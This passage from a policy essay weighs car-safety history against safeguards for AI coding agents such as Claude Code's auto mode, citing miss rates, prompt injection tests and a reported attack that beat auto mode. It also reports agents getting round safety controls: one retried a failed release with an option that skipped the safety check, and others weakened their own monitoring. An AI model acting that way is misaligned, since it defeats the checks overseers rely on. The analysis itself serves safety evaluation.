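The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which could fail if an automated check stops obvious disasters but misses subtle ones, or if users start giving agents access to more valuable systems. If each command that auto mode missed did three times as much damage, attempts would have to grow only 2.6-fold to cancel the gain, and at eight times the damage the gain would be gone even if attempts didn't grow.

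The result is just as sensitive to the check's miss rate. The next table uses the same 86% miss rate for the testers and the earlier assumption of equal damage.

| Share of dangerous commands the check misses | Growth in attempts that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 11%, as in the experiment | 7.8-fold |
| 17%, as in Anthropic's earlier test on real actions | 5.1-fold |
| 40%, a hypothetical case | 2.2-fold |
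| 69%, a hypothetical case | 1.25-fold |
| 81%, as Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous tasks | 1.07-fold |

In the last row, a 7% rise in attempts is enough to cancel the gain. People would probably also do worse on ambiguous tasks than they did in the experiment. But even if they missed every dangerous action, it would take a 23% rise to cancel the gain, slightly less than the 25% increase in code. Whether compensation matters therefore depends mostly on how good the safeguard is, because people can take a lot more risk with a strong check before the gain is lost, but almost no more with a weak one.

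The margin is smaller in Anthropic's data from real use than in the experiment. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. At those rates, auto mode's benefit would disappear if there were 2.6 times as many flagged sessions.

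An advantage of this comparison is that its result already reflects any change in what users attempted during a session. But users chose their own modes, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. The two percentages would not show whether auto mode led people to run more sessions or changed how often the safety systems flagged them.

### Agents and the people outside

These calculations all treat harm as a single total. But protecting one group can put another in more danger, as Peltzman argued about drivers and pedestrians. Auto mode, for example, may protect a user's files well but do little to protect strangers.

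Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages a month, two of which defame someone, and the check stops neither. If the user feels safe enough to let it send 1,250, the expected number of defamatory messages rises to 2.5. The user may be much better protected than before, but strangers face 25% more defamatory messages. The growth factor of 7.8 does not apply to strangers, because the check never reduced their risk. Safeguards that cover harm to third parties, such as approval before publication, would reduce this problem if people read what they approve.

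None of the published figures show that protection is leading people to take more risk. The car evidence suggests the effect on outsiders could be small, but it comes from a device that saves drivers no time or money.

### A study that could settle it

To measure risk compensation directly, a platform could run an automated check on every user's agent, so that nobody works without a safeguard, and tell a randomly chosen half of the users about it. Both groups would get the same permission prompts, so any difference in behaviour would come from knowing about the protection and not from having fewer interruptions. A third group could know about the check and receive no routine prompts, which would show how much more people delegate when supervision takes less time.

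The platform should count dangerous actions per person per month, whether or not the check stopped them. A rate per session would miss the added risk when people run more sessions. The platform should also record which accounts users connect and how valuable the systems are, so that researchers no longer have to assume equal damage. Six months of data would be a sensible minimum, since people need time to learn how much they can rely on the check.

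The study would need many participants because dangerous actions are rare. To have a good chance of detecting a 25% increase, researchers would need roughly 280 dangerous attempts in the group that did not know about the check. If one person in twenty had such an attempt during the six months, each group would need about 5,700 people, or more if a few users accounted for many of the attempts. This is feasible for a large platform, since Anthropic's study of task values drew on about 235,000 people.

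The rollout of auto mode may already have created a rougher test, because Enterprise customers were due to get the new default later than individual and Team customers. Researchers could compare how harm changed in the two groups during the gap, much as Cohen and Einav did with the belt laws. They would have to account for differences between large and small customers, and for any new models released in the same weeks.

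In either design, harm to outsiders would be the hardest to measure. Cohen and Einav could run their test because a federal database records every fatal crash, including those that kill pedestrians. A platform's logs can record that an agent deleted its user's files or sent an email, but they seldom record how the email affected its recipient. Researchers would have to follow up with a sample of recipients or have independent reviewers read what the agents sent and published.

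## When required safeguards do harm or get switched off

Risk compensation would weaken a safeguard that otherwise works, but two American car safeguards failed more directly. Drivers disliked the ignition interlock so much that Congress ended the requirement about fourteen months after cars with the device went on sale. Early airbags killed children in crashes they would probably have survived without them. These two cases are the strongest evidence from cars against requiring safeguards.

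### The ignition interlock

The interlock began as a compromise in October 1971, when the government postponed its passive-restraint rule and let carmakers install seat belts with an interlock in the meantime. NHTSA cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because none existed. According to Albaum, Douglas Toms, who headed NHTSA, saw the device as a way to give carmakers their delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use.

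Ford had repeatedly promoted the idea that year. General Motors and Chrysler welcomed the delay but feared that the device would be unreliable. Volvo said there was no evidence that it would work better than a warning system. Before production began, four makers asked NHTSA to drop it. The agency replied that their worries were speculative and that quality control was the makers' responsibility.

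In nearly all 1974 car models, an interlock kept the engine from starting until the driver and any passenger in the other outer front seat had buckled up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 44% of drivers wore both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 8% in cars with the older buzzer and light.

The interlock still angered drivers. By 19 October 1973, only weeks into the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it and estimated that over 98% were against it. People called it cumbersome and said it infringed their rights. Newspapers reported malfunctions, and many owners disabled their interlocks permanently, often with a mechanic's help. In March 1974, NHTSA estimated belt use in these cars at about 60% and expected it to fall as more owners learned how to disconnect the device.

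Even a fairly reliable interlock would have annoyed people. Suppose it wrongly refused one start in 1,000. Someone who started the car four times a day would be stranded about three times in two years, but might drive for decades without a crash in which a seat belt mattered.

In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the interlock requirement, after a debate in which members repeatedly cited stranded motorists and freedom of choice. John Moss, the amendment's strongest opponent, made little effort to save the interlock and focused on protecting the passive-restraint rule. The Senate voted the same way in September, by 64 to 21. The final law, which President Ford signed on 28 October, gave the Department of Transportation 120 days to end the requirement.

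The interlock also damaged other safeguards. Albaum writes that the public's reaction to it cast a shadow over airbag regulation for ten years. NHTSA had also allowed automatic belts to have an emergency release, as long as an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to reattach them. Congress banned the interlock and the continuous buzzer, but NHTSA kept requiring the release. Owners could then detach the belts for good, which was the reason NHTSA gave in 1981 for repealing the whole passive-restraint requirement.

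### Children killed by airbags

Airbags had killed at least 158 people in the United States by 1 April 2000, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that required an airbag redesign. The dead were 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) raised the total to 284, including 180 children. NHTSA also estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by January 2009, about a hundred for every death it had confirmed.

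The balance was much worse for children. In November 1996 NHTSA knew of 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child, and it credited passenger airbags with saving only 164 people of any age. The Insurance Institute had just compared cars with passenger airbags to cars with only a driver's airbag. With passenger airbags, passenger deaths in frontal crashes were 18% lower overall, but 33% higher than expected among children under ten. A NHTSA study estimated the increase for children under 13 at 13.5%. Albaum notes that the agency included this figure in its report but not in its press release.

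An airbag has to fill the space in front of an occupant before the occupant crosses it, and it pushes hardest as it starts to inflate. Anyone already touching the cover takes that force directly. Eighteen of the children who had died by April 2000 were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads next to the airbag. Almost all of the 74 older children were using neither a belt nor a child seat, and braking had usually thrown them forward before the crash. Only 18 of the 60 drivers are known to have worn their belts properly. Most of the crashes happened at fairly low speeds.

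These deaths are a problem for the theory of passive protection, whose supporters wanted a device that would protect people who took no precautions. Most of the people airbags killed had taken none. In December 1996 Andrew Card, the head of the carmakers' trade association, called the idea of airbags as passive restraints "an illusion we can no longer afford to pursue". Card represented companies that had long preferred belts, but safety experts had also come to see belts and airbags as parts of one system. NHTSA's figures still show a large benefit for people without belts, who made up 72% of the people it credited airbags with saving by March 2000.

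### A test built around an average man

Until March 1997, a car with airbags had to protect dummies the size of an average man when it hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 miles per hour. Carmakers ran the test with both belted and unbelted dummies. An airbag needs a lot of force to stop an unbelted man before he hits the steering wheel, and Albaum blames the unbelted test for the excessive force of early airbags. No test used a dummy of a child or a small woman, so an airbag that would kill either could still pass.

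The rule set a performance standard and did not prescribe a design, however, so it did not force makers to build dangerous airbags. In 1981 a NHTSA contractor, Minicars, reported that it had built and tested inflators with two levels of force, which could protect children who were too close to the airbag. In 1984 the department listed sensors that could detect an occupant's size or position. Makers mostly did not begin introducing these technologies until the late 1990s, and the standard included no test of whether their airbags protected children.

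A performance test for agents could have the same weakness. If testers measured only damage to the deployer's own files and money, an agent that defamed strangers could pass.

### A slow response

Carmakers and regulators already knew about the danger. In 1972 General Motors sponsored experiments in which airbags seriously injured or killed baboons placed too close to them. In 1987 Ford won extra time to develop passenger airbags, partly because it was worried about standing children. In 1991, before any infant had been hurt, NHTSA first warned parents not to put rear-facing infant seats in front of an airbag.

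For several years NHTSA relied mainly on warnings. In 1992 the carmakers' association asked the agency to require a label warning that airbags could kill people sitting close to the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute, which had campaigned for airbags, opposed the request, partly because sitting close was dangerous in any crash. NHTSA required labels on sun visors in 1993 and issued a much stronger warning in October 1995, after several children had died. In March 1997 it let carmakers certify weaker airbags with an easier test.

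NHTSA worried that weaker airbags would fail to save some unbelted adults. Ricardo Martinez, who led the agency at the time, later said that "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". Early evidence suggested that fewer adults would die as a result than the agency had feared. NHTSA found preliminary signs that 1998 models protected people in frontal crashes as well as earlier models did. In their first 27 months on the road, the 1998 models also had 0.48 airbag-caused deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for models from the previous two years.

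Families had also begun seating more young children in the back. In NHTSA's records of fatal crashes, the share of infants and toddlers riding there, in cars with passenger airbags, rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999, so the redesign was only part of the reason for the improvement.

The 2000 rule added crash-test dummies of a small woman and of children aged six, three and one. A passenger airbag now had to switch itself off when a child was in danger or inflate gently enough not to cause serious injury. The rule also cut the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 miles per hour, since a crash at 30 involves 44% more energy. Two consumer groups, Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety, had wanted to keep the higher speed to protect people without belts.

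Carmakers had to start meeting the new requirements in September 2003 and to meet them in all new cars three years later. Most of the improvement came before the requirements took effect. Albaum reports that airbags killed 53 people in 1997 and 6 in 2002. The title of NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) calls the episode "a model for future corrective action", which fits the years after 1996 much better than the years before.

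### Why airbags survived and the interlock did not

Airbags killed hundreds of people, and in 1998 Congress responded by ordering better ones. It had abolished the seat-belt interlock, which nobody blamed for hundreds of deaths. In an October 1996 Gallup poll, when most people had heard about the danger airbags posed to children, 65% still wanted them on both sides in their next vehicle and 18% wanted none.

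Much of the difference is probably due to how often people noticed each device. Drivers had to comply with the interlock on every trip but saw its benefit only in a crash. Airbags required no action from drivers, and some who had walked away from wrecks told reporters about them. The interlock also arrived in almost every new car at once, whereas airbags spread over several years and many early buyers had chosen them.

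Seat belt laws complicate this explanation, because they required the same action as the interlock and most drivers accepted them. People may have objected less to a legal duty to wear a belt than to a car that wouldn't start without one. But no American state required adults to wear belts until ten years after Congress abolished the interlock, and attitudes to belts may have changed by then.

NHTSA also gave people at particular risk from airbags a legal way to turn them off. In January 1997 it proposed letting any owner have a dealer or repair shop deactivate an airbag, which was illegal at the time. Carmakers and insurers objected. Brian O'Neill, the president of the Insurance Institute, thought few people would benefit but feared that without this option the pressure to repeal the whole requirement would become overwhelming. The final rule allowed an on-off switch for people in four groups,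 including drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the steering wheel. By the end of October 1999 NHTSA had authorised switches for 57,183 applicants but knew of only 11,195 installations, in a country with tens of millions of airbag cars. Some repair shops had refused the work for fear of being sued, so the low number does not show that everyone else was content with their airbags, but it does show that a rule can allow a controlled exemption without losing most of its effect.

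Permission prompts on every command share the interlock's main fault of interrupting people who are doing nothing dangerous. A sandbox is closer to an airbag, but it can still interrupt users. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

### False alarms and missed dangers

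Auto mode's automated check has to balance interruptions against protection. Applied to 1,000 ordinary actions and 100 dangerous ones, Anthropic's error rates for the strict first pass and for the full two-stage system give these results:

| | Strict first pass alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 1,000 | 85 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 100 | about 7 | 17 |

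The second pass removes 81 false alarms but adds about ten missed dangers, so it removes roughly eight false alarms for each extra miss. Dangerous actions are much rarer in real work. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second pass would remove about 780 false alarms for each extra miss, which would save 13 hours of work at one minute per false alarm. Many people would accept that much extra work to protect a company's customer database, but few would do so to protect a scratch file.

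After a wrong block, the agent usually just has to retry, but auto mode allows only twenty blocks in a session before the user has to approve actions again. At the strict rate, false alarms alone would reach that limit after about 235 ordinary actions. At the full system's rate, they would reach it after about 5,000, so only the full system would suit an agent that works unattended for hours.

The table's false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but its miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. The full system missed about nine of those, and the first pass alone missed three or four. (The published miss rate of 6.6% for the first pass does not correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic does not explain why.) The apparent increase in misses from adding the second pass therefore rests on five or six actions.

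In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but every new wording did more harm than good.

Better information may ease the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Airbag designers, for example, added sensors that could distinguish a child from an adult. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. It gave no new false-alarm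 rate, so some of the improvement may have come from making the check stricter.

### How often users switch protection off

Many users of Claude Code had removed the permission prompts before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission, a rule that lets a type of command run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

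Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users let the agent run any command at all. Another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a short Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. These users may have meant to approve only one harmless script.

These figures probably overstate the danger. Some people use bypass mode inside an isolated machine, where it may be sensible, and the figures on standing permissions cover only command-line users, who tend to be experienced. Anthropic also published the figures while arguing for auto mode. Even so, people clearly often removed the prompts, just as they had often disconnected the interlock. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were tempting its engineers to turn off permission checks altogether.

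Auto mode partly addresses this problem by suspending the broadest standing permissions, which apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Because people tend to switch off annoying safeguards, a strict check can end up protecting them less than a lenient one. Suppose everyone kept the full system, which catches 83 of 100 dangerous actions. The strict first pass catches about 93, but if its false alarms led 11% of users to run their agents with no check at all, it would also catch only about 83 overall. If more than 11% did so, it would catch fewer than the full system. This calculation assumes that the users who switch off the check face the same dangers as everyone else. If those with the riskiest work switched it off first, the strict check would catch even fewer dangerous actions.

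A mandate could forbid suppliers from offering bypass mode, which would stop people from turning off safeguards through an ordinary setting. They could still switch to another platform or edit the software.

### What "non-optional" can mean

Even non-optional safeguards in cars could be removed, but federal law barred dealers and repair businesses from disabling an airbag, and most owners lacked the skill to do it themselves. A law on agents could similarly bar companies from selling or hosting a version without the required safeguards but leave individuals free to alter their own copies.

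Safeguards would be easier to disable in software than in cars. Disabling an airbag takes tools, but one programmer can remove a check from an open-source platform and publish the altered copy for everyone. A deployer who cannot program could ask a coding agent to make the change. Still, most of the users in Anthropic's figures had removed protection by typing a setting or clicking a button, and many of them might not bother to find and install an altered copy.

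How firmly a safeguard holds also depends on where it sits:

| Where the safeguard sits | How a deployer could get round it | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Switch to another model, or retrain one with downloadable weights | What the platform does with a request the model has already made |
| A hosted service | Move to another supplier, or run the agent on their own computer | Anything that does not pass through the supplier's servers |
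| Installed software | Change a setting or edit the code | Altered copies |
| An outside service, such as a bank or website | Use a different service, or give the agent a person's own login | What the agent does elsewhere |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects people on any platform that uses that model, but only until the deployer switches to another one, as the matplotlib operator did.

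A hosted service is harder to alter because the deployer never has the code that runs on the supplier's servers. Anthropic, for example, uses its own servers to scan what an agent reads for hidden instructions. But the user's choice of mode still determines whether the agent's actions need approval. Even auto mode's absolute ban on sending secrets outside applies only in that mode. To make the ban hold for everyone, a supplier would have to enforce it in every mode.

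Safeguards in installed software also have to work when the agent tries to bypass or weaken them. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent tried to release some software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). A control that runs on the same computer as the agent is safer if the agent's account can't change it.

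Outside services can enforce limits regardless of which model or platform the deployer uses. If the wholesaler's bank caps daily payments at $1,000, the cap still applies if the model is changed, the platform is edited or the agent ignores its instructions. A cap inside the agent's own software might fail in all three cases. Banks already have a reason to offer such limits, because they lose money and customers to fraud.

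Strangers' reputations are much harder to protect this way. Matplotlib's maintainers could reject the agent's code, and did, but they had no control over the blog where it attacked Shambaugh. A blogging company could require a verified owner or hold an agent's posts for review, but the operator could then publish from a private server. For that kind of harm, a determined deployer can easily get around every layer of protection, though a careless one might never try.

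## Which approach has reduced harm

A safeguard that a determined person can remove may still prevent a lot of harm if most people leave it alone. The data for measuring how much are far better for cars than for agents, because NHTSA has kept details of every fatal crash in the United States since 1975. There is no such register for agents, but tests in 2026 measured what some of their safeguards catch and miss.

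### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

NHTSA has to estimate how many people would have died without a safety device, because nobody can count them. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) explains the method with an example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. NHTSA had already estimated each device's effect by comparing cars built just before and just after it was introduced. Energy-absorbing steering columns would reduce drivers' deaths in these crashes by 12.1%, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts would reduce the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and airbags would reduce deaths among belted drivers by another 25.3%, to 381.

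The real calculation works backwards from the people who died. It accounts for which devices their cars had and whether they wore belts, then removes the effect of each device in turn, starting with the newest. By this method, 381 deaths in modern cars imply 1,000 deaths in cars with 1960 equipment, so the three devices together saved 619 people.

Applied to all cars and light trucks from 1960 to 2012, the method gives 613,501 lives saved:

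| Device | Lives saved | Share | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% | Fasten them, unless they are automatic |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% | Nothing |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% | Nothing, though a belt makes them safer |
| Child seats | 9,891 | 2% | Fit and use them |
| Other built-in devices, such as door locks, padding and better brakes | 151,050 | 25% | Nothing |

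The total is more reliable than the shares, which depend on the order in which Kahane removed the devices. In the example, airbags get credit for 129 lives and belts for 369. Removing belts first would change the split to about 222 for airbags and 276 for belts, assuming airbags work equally well for people without belts.

Kahane calls it a "leap of faith" to infer survivors whom nobody can identify. The estimate also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the devices. It is too high if the devices made them drive more dangerously, though studies of belt laws found little sign of this. If deaths had kept climbing, the public might also have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

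### Belts and airbags in 2012

NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2012 by Restraint Use and Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (2013) estimates that seat belts saved 12,174 people aged five or over that year, and frontal airbags saved 2,213 people aged 13 or over. Another 3,031 people would have lived if everyone aged five or over had worn a belt, which is more than the number airbags saved. A further 781 would have lived if every motorcyclist had worn a helmet.

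Kahane's own figures for 2012 are higher, at 15,485 lives saved by belts and 2,930 by airbags. The official estimate is based on nobody wearing a belt in otherwise unchanged cars, while Kahane's figures are based on cars without any of the newer devices. Without electronic stability control, for example, there would be more crashes, and belts would save more people. On either method, belts saved more than five times as many people as airbags. Airbags were common by then, with at least one in front in 95% of cars and 91% of light trucks on the road.

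The timing also suggests that belt use mattered. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, when few cars had airbags. Kahane calls this the only abrupt improvement in the period and attributes it to state laws that led millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years.

Makers therefore had to fit seat belts, the most effective device, and drivers had to wear them, and the law came to require both. Neither built-in protection nor driver responsibility alone explains this result. Airbags, which need no action from the driver, reduced harm less than belts did. Most drivers did not wear the belts they had until states passed laws requiring it, and those laws would have achieved little in 1960, when few cars had belts.

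Passive devices, which required no action, still accounted for about 45% of the lives saved. Steering columns alone saved nearly twice as many people over the period as airbags, which were the subject of a twenty-year political fight.

### How much the rules added

NHTSA's newer *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. But automakers had installed some of the safety equipment before any rule required it.

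Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, tried to separate voluntary adoption of safety devices from adoption due to the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS). For each standard, they found the share of new vehicles that already complied just before NHTSA proposed it, and treated that share as voluntary in every later year. If 30% of cars had a device before the proposal and all of them had it afterwards, they would attribute the device to the rule in the other 70%.

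| | Makers' own choice | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, in 2019 dollars | $464 billion | $586 billion |
| Benefit, including quality of life | $6.4 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | about $14 | about $19 |

This definition attributes 63% of the benefit to rules, which is probably too much, because makers would have kept adding some devices without a rule, as they did when buyers began asking for airbags. It also errs in the other direction by counting a device as voluntary if the maker added it before the rule was proposed, even under pressure from a state or in fear of a federal rule. The benefits also depend on state laws that persuaded people to wear their seat belts, and the split between rules and voluntary action does not separate out the effect of those laws. The figures are good evidence that the standards were worth their cost, but weaker evidence of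 what makers would have done without them.

### Harm in flagged agent sessions

The nearest equivalent for agents is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. Serious harm meant a score of 7 or above. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

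These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged, so they don't show how often each mode led to serious harm overall. Suppose users ran a million sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 5,000 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 120 in auto mode, making auto mode nearly twice as dangerous despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged the same number in each mode, auto mode would be less than half as dangerous. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to compare the overall rates, or a margin of error.

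Users' choice of mode may also bias the comparison. People who work on live systems may keep manual approval because a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people who chose auto mode may have given their agents longer and riskier jobs, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

The scoring could also favour auto mode because auto mode's check and the model that scored the sessions may make similar mistakes. If both wrongly conclude that a user agreed to an action, the check lets it through and the scoring model does not count it. The measure also excludes harm that the user asked for, so if an operator ordered an attack on a stranger, the attack would not be counted.

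The comparison is moderate evidence that auto mode reduces harm. It is more convincing alongside the experiment with 1,053 testers, where people and the check judged the same commands and nobody chose a mode.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

The prompt injection test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic also avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, because every set-up faced the same 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but the check accounts for little of that, because almost none succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode either.

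The Codex results show more clearly what an automated check adds. With full access and no review, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. With automated review, 42 (5.83%) succeeded. The review therefore cut successful attacks on that model by about 70%.

Auto mode may still be vulnerable despite its perfect score. Running one scenario ten times doesn't provide ten independent tests, and even 72 different scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with attacks working in about 4% of similar scenarios. Real attackers also look for weaknesses the test didn't cover. In August 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, beat auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode even stopped the agent from shutting down the malicious program.

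A supplier can use outside attacks to improve a check. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), for example, describes how Apollo Research inserted dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a recommendation for each weakness it found. The difficult questions included when the check should step in, what counts as a user's permission, and where the agent may send information.

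After Anthropic changed the check, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that the company had never seen. The revised check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That fall does not apply to everyday use, because the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes. But the improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had fixed more than the particular examples Apollo showed it.

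### When the user states the limit

The closest parallel to the seat belt comes from an experiment published in November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a correct list of what the agent was allowed to change, but the request often left part of that list unclear. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying to leave colleagues' files alone.

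The automated checks approved most of the actions that went beyond the limits: 13 of 24 for Claude Code, 28 of 35 for Qwen Code and 78 of 84 for Codex. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Using a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code, but only because that model refused to give a verdict on any of the cases that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

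In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated whose files or systems the agent could change, and in which part of the system. They put the same recorded actions to the checks again:

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the limit stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limit stated |
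|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also behaved better. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

As with seat belts, the built-in safeguard worked much better once the user did something. But the researchers wrote the sentences themselves, using the answer key, and did not test whether users would write good ones. Yan's participants were reluctant to commit themselves even when the interface asked them to, choosing "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules. The simulation enforced those 16 rules strictly, so they blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. Overall, the 140 rules protected less well than people who judged every action or the automated reviewer, but only the gap with the people remained reliable after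 correction for multiple comparisons.

### The evidence for each kind of safeguard

The table below applies the ladder of safeguards to cars and agents. It separates changeable defaults that need a person's attention from those that work unattended, because the two perform very differently. The last row covers devices that work only if the user also does something.

| Safeguard | Evidence of effect | Strength | Who is protected |
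|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Publicity and buzzers hardly changed belt use | Good for cars, none for agents | People who heed it |
| Changeable default that needs attention | With permission prompts, people stopped 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and about 60% of unwanted actions in Yan's | Moderate, since neither study used people's own work | The user, and strangers if the user considers them |
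| Changeable default that works unattended | Auto mode stopped 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but missed about half or more of the forbidden actions when limits were unclear | Moderate | Mainly the user and the user's organisation |
| Default that is hard to change | 44% of drivers wore full belts with the ignition interlock, against 8% with a buzzer, but Congress soon ended the requirement | Good for the first months, none for agents | People in the car |
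| Non-optional safeguard | Built-in car devices saved about 274,000 lives, and a check on every email prevented all breaches in Voroshilov's simulated firm | Strong for cars, weak for agents | People in the car, and people the agent might email |
| Built-in device that the user must also use | Seat belts saved about 330,000 lives, and stated limits cut the share of forbidden actions that checks approved from 67–92% to 8–26% | Strong for cars, moderate for agents | People in the car, and owners of files the agent might change |

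For agents, evidence is most limited for non-optional safeguards, which supporters of a mandate want most. This is partly because few platforms have them, so researchers have had little to measure. The case for requiring them relies more on evidence from cars, which are only partly comparable to agents.

### How far the car comparison carries

The most obvious difference between cars and agents is that harm from cars is easier to count. A road death is easy to recognise, and NHTSA's records let researchers check whether a safety device worked. Some plausible devices did not save lives. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* notes that antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but did not reduce deaths. There is no similar count of the people agents have defamed or the files they have lost, and suppliers disclose little. Staufer and colleagues found no public information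 for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. Nobody could tell whether a particular safeguard was working, which weakens the case for requiring it now. The evidence will stay poor without logs and incident reports, so the case for requiring those is stronger.

Car hardware changes slowly. In 2012 every new car had electronic stability control, but only about a fifth of vehicles on the road did. An agent platform can change its default for most of its users in one release. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* records that version 2.1.283 extended auto mode as the starting setting to every plan. Fast updates favour built-in safeguards, because a supplier can correct a bad one in days, while the airbags that killed children stayed on the road for years. But a supplier can remove a good safeguard just as quickly, as OpenClaw did when it dropped permission prompts in April. A rule would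 therefore need to cover later versions as well as the first release.

Software is also less consistent than hardware. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's check on the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A regulator could not certify such a check after one successful test, which is a reason to favour repeated testing over a simple certificate.

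NHTSA's follow-up studies found that the effectiveness of seat belts, airbags and stability control stayed about the same over the years. Attackers, unlike crashes, adapt to safeguards, so one that stops every attack in July may fail in August. This strengthens the objection that a fixed list of safeguards becomes outdated, but it also favours giving suppliers a continuing duty, since few deployers could keep up with new attacks themselves.

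However, anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-source platform and publish the altered copy. A mandate on suppliers would therefore reduce harm from determined wrongdoers less than car standards reduced harm from careless drivers.

The last difference is that an agent's victims are often strangers, whereas nearly all of the 613,501 people in Kahane's total were in cars or light trucks. Only about 2,900, or one in 200, were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. A deployer has less reason to protect strangers than a driver has to wear a seat belt. This difference strengthens the case for a mandate in principle, but it also makes the success of seat belts and airbags poor evidence that a mandate would protect strangers.

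Brakes are a better guide because they can prevent a car from hitting someone, while belts and airbags cushion the people inside once a crash has happened. Improved brakes saved about 18,350 people, 2,790 (15%) of whom were outside the vehicle. A sandbox that protects the deployer's files is more like a belt, and a check on what the agent sends or publishes is more like a brake.
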